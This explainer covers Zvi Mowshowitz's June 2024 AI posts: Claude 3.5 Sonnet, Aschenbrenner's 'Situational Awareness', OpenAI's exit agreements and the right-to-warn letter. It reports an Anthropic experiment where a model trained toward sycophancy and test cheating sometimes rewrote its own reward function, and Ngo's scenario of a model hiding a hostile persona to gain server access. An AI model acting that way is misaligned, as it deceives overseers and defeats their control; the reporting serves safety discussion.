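# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI posts of June 2024: "Situational Awareness", the right to warn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and SB 1047

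## What did Mowshowitz publish in June 2024, and how good were the AI models he was writing about?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that reports and judges each week's news in artificial intelligence. Its page on the publishing platform Substack, in a copy that includes the post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), lists over 32,000 subscribers and weekly AI updates as the current focus, with policy, rationality, medicine, education and games among the other subjects. The posts also appear on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers read and comment. According to the show notes for *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he is "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle" and writes more than five long posts a week.

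### The month's posts

In June 2024 Mowshowitz published four weekly roundups, numbered 67 to 70, and at least nine posts on single AI subjects. Most of the exact dates below come from the LessWrong copies, and dates marked "about" are inferred from his weekly schedule.

- About 6 June: *AI #67*.
- 6 June: *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, on amendments to a California AI safety bill.
- Shortly before 10 June: *Quotes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Paper*, an attempt to cut a former OpenAI researcher's long essay series by roughly 80 percent.
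- 10 June: *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a commentary on an interview of about four and a half hours.
- 14 June: *AI #68*. The same week brought *AiPhone*, on Apple's plan to build AI into all its devices.
- Between roundups 68 and 69: *The Leopold Model: Analysis and Reactions*, *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* and *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*.
- About 20 June: *AI #69*.
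- 21 June: a post on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.
- 24 June: *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.
- About 27 June: *AI #70*.

*AI #69* is typical of his roundups. It opens with a few paragraphs on the week's biggest events and a list of topics he has yet to cover. A table of contents follows, with 25 entries, most with a short joke or verdict. Many of the headings recur each week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects practical uses that worked, and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" collects disappointments. (A large language model, or LLM, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. It produces text piece by piece, using patterns it learned in training.) The sections near the end include "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone". In between, he adds sections on the week's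 events. This issue has one on a former National Security Agency director joining OpenAI's board and one on Donald Trump's remarks about AI, which he transcribed at length.

Much of the text within a section is quoted from other people. In one item, a user named Ethan reports a method that stores an image as 32 tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024, for a total of 320 bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for many years, uses the result to mock people who would have called such compression impossible even for a superintelligence. The researcher known as Davidad objects that it is still impossible, and shows a picture of a passphrase that alone holds 480 bits. Mowshowitz then adds a few sentences of his own, saying that Davidad is right in theory and the method must lose most details, but that the result is still impressive. The quotations are several times longer than his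 comments, so a hurried reader can easily credit him with something Yudkowsky wrote.

### His view of the race

Throughout these posts, Mowshowitz believes that the major labs should not push frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, forward faster. He expects them to be followed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and then by artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable than any human. He thinks nobody yet knows how to align such systems, which means getting them to reliably pursue what their developers or users intend.

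Mowshowitz gave part of his reasoning in *AI #70*, in reply to the journalist Timothy Lee. Lee had written that he never understood why people would hand strategic decisions to AI when they could ask for recommendations and follow the ones that made sense. Mowshowitz answered that if capabilities keep advancing, those who let AIs decide will beat those who do not. Past some point, he argued, people who overrule the AI will get worse results by their own standards, and lose time as well. This does not fully answer Lee's point that a computer can advise that victory would mean losing 10,000 soldiers, but whether victory is worth that loss is a question of values. Mowshowitz's answer works only if the AI already has those values right. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem, so this gap in his argument is hardly reassuring.

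He also doubts that developers could build an AI first and contain it afterwards. *AI #69* discusses the example of putting cookies in a box to avoid eating them, which helps someone who is mildly tempted but does nothing for someone who badly wants a cookie. He thinks restrictions on an AI likewise hold best when the system is too weak to be dangerous, and everything looks fine until it is strong enough to break out.

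An experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave him a more concrete example. Its researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with flattering the user's political views, then praising bad poetry, then cheating on engineering tests. At the end, the model had a chance to rewrite its own reward function, the code that scores its behaviour. It rarely did so, and a model without this training never did. Mowshowitz thought the low rate was to be expected, given a few examples set against millions of earlier ones. He worried about how ordinary the first steps are, since real users do give more approval to a model that agrees with them.

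Mowshowitz criticizes the companies' ambitions but is not hostile to their products. He describes himself as an optimist about jobs in the short term, tries new models as they come out and recommends the ones he likes. But when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced a new company to build superintelligence, *AI #69* called it "The Worst Possible Thing".

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the second half of June, and Mowshowitz called it the "new clear best (non-tiny) LLM". He saw two reasons to use a different model. Someone might need a smaller one, for which he recommended Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or might need open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify), which Anthropic did not offer.

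Price and speed mattered a lot in this verdict. Developers pay for models by the token, a word or piece of a word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, a fifth of the price of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's larger, older and less capable model. Anthropic said it was also twice as fast as Opus, which matched Mowshowitz's experience, and anyone could use it free on the web or on an iPhone. He noticed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had now each produced a faster, cheaper model good enough to be the main one, without updating its biggest model.

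The research group Epoch AI confirmed that Sonnet led on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In Anthropic's own comparisons with Opus, specialist raters preferred Sonnet up to 82 percent of the time in law and 73 percent in finance and in philosophy. Mowshowitz discounted Anthropic's figures because they were the highest results. He expected a win rate nearer 60 percent on Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. He thought that would still put Sonnet first, probably by a decent margin, but added that there had been surprises before.

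A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet* pointed out that Arena rated GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model, at 1287 and Sonnet at 1271. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 16-point gap means that users should prefer GPT-4o about 52 percent of the time. The two were nearly tied, but Sonnet was not first. The essayist Gwern suggested that short, low-effort prompts might miss what Claude does well in long conversations, or that Claude's users might lean towards coding, where it was strongest. In *AI #71*, Mowshowitz noted that two other ranking systems gave Sonnet a substantial lead, which fitted his own experience. His forecast about Arena was wrong. His opinion of the model had decent support elsewhere, although by then he was choosing among rankings partly by whether they agreed with him.

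In *AI #70*, Mowshowitz wrote that he did not think Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI for good, because OpenAI was at the end of its product cycle and would probably retake the visible lead with GPT-5. The same issue quotes the pseudonymous Teortaxes, who found Sonnet "deceptively pretentious" and poor at following instructions, and thought it silly to move automated systems over to it. Mowshowitz was more inclined to believe the many users who had switched and reported better results.

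The main new feature was Artifacts, a second window beside the conversation where the user can watch and edit the code, document or web page Claude is working on. Mowshowitz said he had not tried it yet. He relied on accounts from people like Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI. Mollick gave Claude a 78-page PDF and got back an accurate infographic of its findings. AI editing has since become good enough for Mowshowitz, according to the show notes for his 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution.

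Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved most at coding. In an internal Anthropic test, models had to fix pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared body of code, in a sealed environment without internet access. Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38 percent. Because Anthropic was privately testing its own products, the results are better evidence of progress within Anthropic than of how Sonnet compared with GPT-4o. Alex Albert of Anthropic, who published the numbers, predicted that within a year LLMs would be writing a large percentage of all code.

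Albert's post started an argument over recursive self-improvement, the idea that using AI to build better AI could set off an accelerating loop. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns on AI risk, said the post showed what recursive self-improvement looks like in practice. The policy writer Dean Ball said it showed people getting work done with powerful tools. Trevor Levin complained that the term had once meant an AI able to improve itself autonomously, but had stretched to cover any AI that is useful to AI developers. Mowshowitz agreed with Ball that higher productivity is good, but thought the danger begins when the labour, time and computing needed for the next improvement fall faster than improvements get harder to find, because each step then speeds up the next. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nowhere near that point, but if it really had sped up engineering inside Anthropic, "that is how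 it begins".

The same model failed on puzzles that a six-year-old could solve. Colin Fraser asked how this fit with Anthropic's claim of substantially improved reasoning. Mowshowitz replied that people pick these puzzles because children can do them and LLMs cannot, and that users had found the same failures in many earlier models. He gave Anthropic credit for not training the model on those particular puzzles to avoid looking foolish. His reply explains why the failures turn up within hours of every release, but it does not really answer Fraser, who wanted to know what they imply about the model's reasoning. A model that mistakes a new puzzle for a familiar one will presumably make the same mistake when nobody is testing for it.

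### Safety testing and privacy

The UK government's AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Mowshowitz thought this was very good news, because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said such testing was difficult to arrange. Google DeepMind had also given the institute access, and Mowshowitz hoped the two examples would put pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic rated the model ASL-2 on its scale of AI safety levels, meaning it had found no capabilities worrying enough to require stricter precautions. Mowshowitz doubted there was a safety problem, but he complained that Anthropic had published much less detail than Google had for Gemini 1.5, and so had missed a chance to set a precedent.

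The institute's May update on earlier models gives an outside view of what AI could do that spring. *AI #70* reports that the institute tested models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and that none succeeded at long tasks. The checks on safeguards, in Mowshowitz's words, "did not go well".

He also praised Anthropic for promising not to train on users' data without explicit permission. A reader corrected him in a comment on the LessWrong copy, quoting the company's terms. These allowed Anthropic to use conversations that its systems had flagged for safety review without the user's agreement, including to train models for its trust and safety team.

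### Had Anthropic promised not to do this?

Many people believed that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They could still argue about whether Claude 3 Opus had advanced it, but Mowshowitz thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly had.

Mikhail Samin said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told multiple people the company would not release models that pushed the frontier, and posted screenshots in support. Dustin Moskovitz and Gwern had made similar statements. Anthropic's employees consistently replied that the company had never promised this. It had said it would consider the effect on the frontier, and had done so when it held back the first Claude.

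Mowshowitz looked into it and largely accepted the employees' account of what Anthropic had committed to. The company had made clear that it would seek to avoid advancing the frontier and that it saw doing so as a cost, but it had apparently made no hard promise, and he knew of no hard commitment that it had broken. But he thought the company was willing to let people believe one thing about its plans and then act differently. He had been unhappy with it earlier in the month too, when *AI #67* included the entry *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* By the time of the review, he thought its strategy was essentially to stop communicating.

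The two accounts can be reconciled. Amodei could have privately described an intention that the company never wrote down as policy, and the listeners could have taken it for a promise. If so, Anthropic broke no commitment, and people outside the company have good reason to ignore whatever its leaders say informally. Mowshowitz similarly advised looking closely at which commitments are firm and planning accordingly.

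He thought the more important question was how much Anthropic's releases speed up other labs. One Anthropic employee doubted that they do. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee Roon had joked that Anthropic was "controlled opposition" whose purpose was to frighten OpenAI's technical staff. Mowshowitz found it implausible that the releases had no effect, but reasonably plausible that the effect was small, and more so as the number of competitors grew, because companies already going as fast as they can cannot speed up. Still, he found it hard to believe that a model this good did not push people at rival labs to work faster or worry a little less about safety. This position is milder than his general view of the race would suggest. Any lab could also use the same argument to excuse its own releases, by saying that the others were already going as fast as they could.

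### DeepSeek and the ARC Prize

DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor that few Western readers then followed, had released DeepSeek-Coder-v2 a day before new rankings came out on BigCodeBench, a test of programming ability. The model has 236 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 21 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. In *AI #69* Mowshowitz called it "super impressive" and one of the best signs so far that China could compete, provided the benchmark proved to be good. He also cited a paper that found the model weak at following instructions. According to *AI #71*, Arena ranked it 21st about two weeks later, behind a Google model with 9 billion parameters. His caution about a day-old result was sensible, though Arena tests general conversation and DeepSeek had built this model for code.

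*AI #69* also covers a million-dollar prize that the AI researcher François Chollet had helped to launch. It would go to the first system to score 85 percent on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Chollet designed the puzzles so that memorised knowledge would be of little use, and argued that LLMs mostly memorise. He said OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into LLMs. Mowshowitz did not believe this, though he hoped it was true. He admired the prize but disputed the theory behind it. When he solved the sample puzzles himself, he ran through familiar patterns such as symmetry, frequency and enclosure, which felt to him closer to memorisation than Chollet wanted to admit.

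Within six days, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had a partial solution to the challenge. He had GPT-4o write about 5,000 small Python programs per puzzle, each a guess at the rule, kept those that fitted the examples best and then had the model debug them. The method solved 51 percent of a sample from the harder test set, where the previous best public result was 34 percent. It also solved 71 percent of an easier set, on which people score 85 percent. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points. If that rate held, going from 51 to 85 percent would take about eleven more doublings, or over ten million programs per puzzle. The entry could not win because the prize rules excluded the tools it used. Traders on a prediction market gave a 51 percent chance that someone would claim the money by the end of 2025.

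## What did he accept and reject in "Situational Awareness"?

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, and in June he published *Situational Awareness*, 165 pages of essays on where AI was heading over the next decade. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he had by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

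Mowshowitz wrote three posts about the essays. The first consists almost entirely of quotations. In the second, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he comments on the claims made in Aschenbrenner's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The interview is mostly about what happens once AGI arrives, so he accepts Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts there for the sake of argument. In the third, he analyses the essays in full, restating their argument as about forty claims, giving a rough probability for nearly all of them and collecting other people's reactions. Aschenbrenner reviewed a draft, and after they discussed it, Mowshowitz found that their views were much closer than he had realised.

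### The argument in five groups

The analysis sorts the claims into five groups, and the one on capabilities supports all the others. Aschenbrenner starts from the trend in training compute, which grows about threefold a year. Better algorithms add another threefold gain, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. "Unhobbling", his word for giving a model tools, time to think and other aids, adds more. By his account GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, a smart high-schooler. Extending these trends makes AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". It would be a drop-in remote worker, an AI that a company could assign a job as it would a person working remotely. AI research would be among the first jobs automated. Decades of progress would then fit into a year, and superintelligence would follow within a few years at most.

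Aschenbrenner is worried but hopeful about alignment, which he treats as a difficult but ordinary engineering problem. Developers would impose "side constraints", rules that forbid certain kinds of behaviour, and use AI systems to do much of the remaining research. A country or company with a comfortable lead, which he calls a margin of safety, could slow down near the end to get alignment right.

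On electrical power, Aschenbrenner expects data centres to house a cluster of chips costing $100 billion, and perhaps one costing $1 trillion. In the interview he linked AGI to a cluster drawing 10 gigawatts and said people were already discussing 100 gigawatts. American power generation has not grown for decades, so he wants it expanded quickly, mainly with natural gas. He opposes putting the clusters in places like the United Arab Emirates, where the host government could seize the chips or copy the models.

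Aschenbrenner thinks security at the leading labs cannot keep out a determined state, and that China will take the labs' methods now and their finished models later unless the US government steps in.

Aschenbrenner argues that even a few months' lead in superintelligence would decide a war, and that the American and Chinese governments will eventually see this. He expects Washington to then take control of the labs' work through a partnership like the ones it has with defence contractors, an arrangement he calls The Project. He sees almost no hope of a deal with China unless America first has an overwhelming lead.

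Aschenbrenner told Mowshowitz that this was not a call to race at any cost, as many readers had thought. He believes a close race almost certainly ends badly. The Project is supposed to prevent one by putting a single well-guarded effort so far ahead that it can slow down when it matters.

### Security, power and American data centres

Mowshowitz agreed most strongly with "Situational Awareness" on security. He gave a 95 percent probability to the claim that the labs' defences are far too weak, pointing out that the labs had admitted they were not trying to stop state attackers. He also noted that poor security defeats the purpose of racing China, because if China can steal a model, better American software helps China advance too.

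He was 90 percent confident that the clusters belong in America or allied countries, and about 80 percent confident that power will soon be the bottleneck. He had not thought much about power before, but several people he asked confirmed that America has enough natural gas. He wanted faster permits for power plants whether or not AGI was near. The recommendations on security and power were easy to accept because they make sense even if every forecast about superintelligence is wrong.

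### Alignment

Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner both said their decisive disagreement was over how hopeful to be about alignment. Many of Mowshowitz's conclusions would change if he were as hopeful as Aschenbrenner, and Aschenbrenner's would change if he were sceptical enough.

Mowshowitz considers alignment a multidisciplinary problem with many stages that people must solve on the first try. He does not believe that constraints written in plain English will hold an AI much smarter than the people who wrote them. He also distrusts the plan to have AIs do the alignment research, because it depends on people checking the results, and he denies that checking work is easier than producing it in the cases that matter most. He thinks that even if alignment were solved, competitive pressure to hand decisions over to AI would remain.

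Aschenbrenner's former colleague Richard Ngo described a concrete way the plan could fail. A model develops a second, hostile personality during training and learns to hide it. The lab then has the model write the lab's internal code, as a drop-in AI researcher would, which gives it access to the servers. Mowshowitz did not consider this the strongest case available, but included it because Ngo wrote it as a direct reply.

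Mowshowitz said he was not trying to prove that alignment is this hard, just as Aschenbrenner had only sketched the case for optimism. The post states both positions clearly but gives an undecided reader little reason to choose one over the other.

### His probabilities

| Claim | Mowshowitz's estimate |
|---|---|
| The trend lines in computing and training hold for a while longer | 85% |
| If so, they bring roughly the capabilities Aschenbrenner expects | about 50% |
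| A drop-in worker able to do AI research then brings at least a soft takeoff | 90% |
| Alignment is an ordinary engineering problem | 20% |
| Side constraints are enough for superintelligence | 5% |
| People solve alignment, given a large lead and several spare years | 40% |
| People solve alignment with little time | about 10% |
| No good deal with China exists | 60% |

A soft takeoff here means that AI transforms the world over a few years, while a hard one might take days. The second and third estimates are each conditional on the one before. Mowshowitz did not multiply the top three, but doing so gives 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.90 ≈ 0.38 as the chance of a takeoff by Aschenbrenner's route at some point, with no 2027 deadline. For the deadline, Mowshowitz cited his own prediction market, where traders put the chance of a drop-in worker by the end of 2027 at 33 percent.

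The result depends almost entirely on the 50 percent estimate. Changing it to 30 percent brings the chain to 0.23, and changing it to 70 percent brings it to 0.54. This was also the figure he trusted least. He wrote that his intuitions contradicted each other and every answer sounded crazy, and he warned readers that they would find inconsistencies among his numbers. The estimates are useful for seeing where he disagreed and by how much, but they are too rough to support a forecast.

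Mowshowitz's two estimates for solving alignment support Aschenbrenner's case more than the surrounding prose does. In his estimates, a few spare years quadruple the chance of success, which is a good argument for having a lead. But they raise it only to 40 percent, so the plan would still fail more often than it works. Mowshowitz also answers that nobody will know which model is the dangerous one until it exists, and that a leader can probably pause only once. A country might therefore use its lead too early or never use it.

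### China and decision theory

The Project depends on governments noticing in time what is happening. Aschenbrenner compared the situation to Covid, when governments were slow and then acted drastically. Mowshowitz drew the opposite lesson from Covid, because governments acted well after it was too late. He put the chance that both governments would notice in time on Aschenbrenner's schedule at no more than 70 percent. Patel had suggested in the interview that a lab might use its first AI researchers only to build better ones, so outsiders would see nothing until everything happened at once. Aschenbrenner expected a more gradual and visible change. Mowshowitz sided with Patel and added that a lab wanting to avoid a government takeover would have good reason to hide its progress.

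His other main disagreement with Aschenbrenner was over a deal with China. He put the chance of "no good deal" at 60 percent, or 80 percent once he allowed for governments failing to recognise a good offer, and he suspected America was more likely than China to refuse. Aschenbrenner said any agreement would collapse because either side could break out of it too easily. Mowshowitz replied that the necessary clusters are huge and expensive, which gives inspectors something to look for. He put the chance that a stable deal was possible in theory at 50 percent or more. He also feared a Chinese victory less than Aschenbrenner did, provided the Chinese system was safe, and put only 25 percent on a future that was dystopian under China but not under America.

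He thought this came from a philosophical mistake. He argued that much of "Situational Awareness" rests on causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action that causes the best results, treating other agents' choices as fixed unless the action changes them. He prefers functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its method of deciding gave one answer or another, because other agents may be using the same method or predicting its output.

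Mowshowitz thought that Aschenbrenner, by reasoning causally, had assumed the race he was predicting. Suppose two copies of one program must each decide whether to race. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if both hold back. A causal reasoner therefore races, while a functional reasoner holds back because it sees that the copies will give the same answer.

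This shows that a race is not logically necessary, but not that America and China can avoid one. The example works because the programs are identical and each has that information. The two governments are large organisations with different aims and no reliable view of each other's reasoning. If only one of them holds back, it loses. Mowshowitz conceded that, given the actual players, a race would quite likely be unavoidable if superintelligence came soon.

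Mowshowitz's better arguments do not need functional decision theory. States that care only about consequences can keep an agreement when inspectors would catch cheating and the penalty would outweigh the gain. Someone who uses causal decision theory can also see that an essay calling the race inevitable may help to start it. As Mowshowitz pointed out, functional decision theory also creates a new problem, because superintelligent systems that used it might cooperate with each other as if they were one agent, which would wreck many plans for keeping humans in control.

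### What other readers said

Yudkowsky objected to the labels on the right-hand axis of the graph behind the 2027 forecast, not to its straight line. The labels turn amounts of computing into school grades and finally into an automated AI researcher. He wrote that nobody knows how far along that axis human-level research lies, so AGI by 2027 is plausible only "because we are too ignorant to rule it out".

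Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, also accepted the trend line and rejected the labels. He said that GPT-4 has far more stored knowledge than a high-schooler but is worse at handling new problems than a preschooler. Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-4 was a poor match for a high-schooler, though he thought Aschenbrenner's predictions about useful capabilities could still come true. Mowshowitz made the same distinction in his estimates, giving 85 percent to the left-hand axis and 50 percent to the right.

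Davidad recalculated the forecast with growth rates from Epoch AI and got the second quarter of 2028. Davidad himself thought the third quarter of 2029 was the single most likely date, and his median was the second quarter of 2031. Mowshowitz did not contest these dates. He was less confident than Aschenbrenner about timing, but said he would have no right to be shocked if Aschenbrenner turned out to be correct.

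Sam Harsimony doubted that superintelligence would win wars so easily. He argued that rivals would catch up, that a few years would be too short to build the necessary weapons, and that disabling a nuclear arsenal in time was unrealistic. Mowshowitz sided with Aschenbrenner here. He expected the leader to pull further ahead unless someone stole the model, and expected a way to neutralise nuclear weapons to turn up, though he could not say how. This is one of his weaker replies. His position also makes his hopes for cooperation harder to defend, because if superintelligence is that decisive, each side has more reason to cheat on a deal or to bomb the other's data centres first. Mowshowitz thought uncertainty about how close anyone was to superintelligence would usually discourage an attack.

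Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed that superintelligence might be 5 to 15 years away and wanted an international ban on building it. Aschenbrenner considers such a ban impossible to agree on or enforce, and Bensinger considers Aschenbrenner's plan almost certain to fail. Mowshowitz wrote that if both are right about each other's plans and no third option exists, we probably all die.

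### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The trend lines have held up well. Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, checked the essays' numbers against public data and found them mostly accurate. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Claude grade the main claims. As of March 2026, investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast, benchmark results were about as Aschenbrenner expected, and the government response was behind. Claude did most of that grading, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, another retrospective, also rates his forecasts on computing and energy above those on politics.

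Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his prediction that open-weight models would fall years behind. Mowshowitz largely shared this view, giving about 70 percent to the gap widening. According to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best closed models in June 2026. If anyone can download a similar model within months, locking down the labs gains much less time than Aschenbrenner assumed. One commenter objected that the gap was still large enough to drive an arms race.

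Whether the lines translate into real ability is now largely a question about time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. On the original chart from the evaluation group METR, the horizon of the best models doubled every four months. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

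AI models do less well on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside two labs. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

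Even so, AI is already speeding up AI research, which is the step Aschenbrenner's takeoff depends on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised and wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. His 2024 estimate of 50 percent now looks too low, although Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year off.

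So far the Project does not exist, and the US and Chinese governments have started to talk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how that will work.

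These talks count somewhat against Aschenbrenner's view that only overwhelming American strength could bring China to an agreement. They are little evidence of whether a deal on superintelligence would last, because nothing the leaders announced limits how capable a model either country may build. Xi called for cooperation on safety at Shenzhen and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That fits Mowshowitz's guess that the American government would be the more reluctant one. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open.

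## What did he conclude about OpenAI, the "right to warn" letter and Sutskever's new company?

### Aschenbrenner's firing

In his interview with Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner described how he lost his job at OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security could not stop foreign governments from stealing its models or its key research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. OpenAI's leaders were unhappy, and the human resources department gave him an official warning. He said someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

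In the spring of 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner had not signed the letter in which most of the staff demanded that the board resign. OpenAI then searched his files and messages and fired him for leaking. The alleged leak was a document of safety and security ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal practice. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. When he asked what was confidential in the rest, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. His team had publicly announced a four-year plan, so he did not think the date was a secret.

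By his account, the company also said it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because it had already warned him over the memo. His first equity was about to vest. OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed its exit documents, but he refused.

In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz told readers to go to the interview itself and warned that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story. He added that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. If the account was true and complete, he wrote, the leak was at best a pretext and OpenAI had fired a whistleblower. He also thought the firing had probably helped drive out Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led Aschenbrenner's team, but he gave no evidence. He had better grounds for criticising OpenAI over its promise to give the team 20 percent of the company's computing power. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI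 recruited people with that promise and then broke it.

OpenAI replied in July, in a New York Times story reprinted as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A spokeswoman said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". CryptoSlate quotes her as adding that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before he joined. The incident was a breach of the company's internal messaging system in early 2023. If Aschenbrenner meant the same breach, the two accounts conflict. He may have meant another one, since, according to a footnote to the interview transcript, an earlier link pointed to the wrong incident and was withdrawn. In its published reply, OpenAI denies his main charge but does not mention the warning from human resources or what it told him when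 it fired him. Mowshowitz's conclusion remains plausible but unproved.

### The exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to build AGI responsibly. His exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. If he did not sign within 60 days, he would lose his vested equity, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) valued at nearly $2 million. Like Aschenbrenner, he refused. His case was worse in one respect, because OpenAI was threatening to take back pay he had already earned, whereas Aschenbrenner was offered something in exchange for his signature. Mowshowitz thought the offer to Aschenbrenner was terrible policy too.

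The agreement itself was secret. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, said that even after the company released him from it, he hesitated to say so because he had also promised not to reveal that it existed. He wrote to ask for permission first.

OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox published some of the documents, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company then emailed former employees. Schlatter's email released him from the non-disparagement clause, but William Saunders reported that others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Mowshowitz found this much less comforting. A statement of intent leaves the obligation in place, so a former employee about to publish something damaging would have to trust OpenAI not to change its plans.

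Beth Barnes of METR, another former employee, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email from OpenAI had any legal effect. She had also received advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. The main exceptions she knew of were people like Sutskever, whose agreements bound both sides. By mid-June, then, the clause itself was probably not much of a threat.

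OpenAI still had considerable control over employees' equity. Former employees could sell theirs only in sales that the company arranged, and CNBC reported that at least two of these sales capped former employees at $2 million and current ones at $10 million. The company could also buy back anyone's equity at "fair market value", and employees had told the tax authorities that this value was zero when they received the equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity or bought any for nothing. It also said it did not expect to change its new policy of giving everyone the same terms, but Mowshowitz did not consider that a promise.

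### The letter of 4 June

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

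The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than the public about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements prevent it. Ordinary whistleblower laws do not help much either, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks in question were perfectly legal to run. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

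1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
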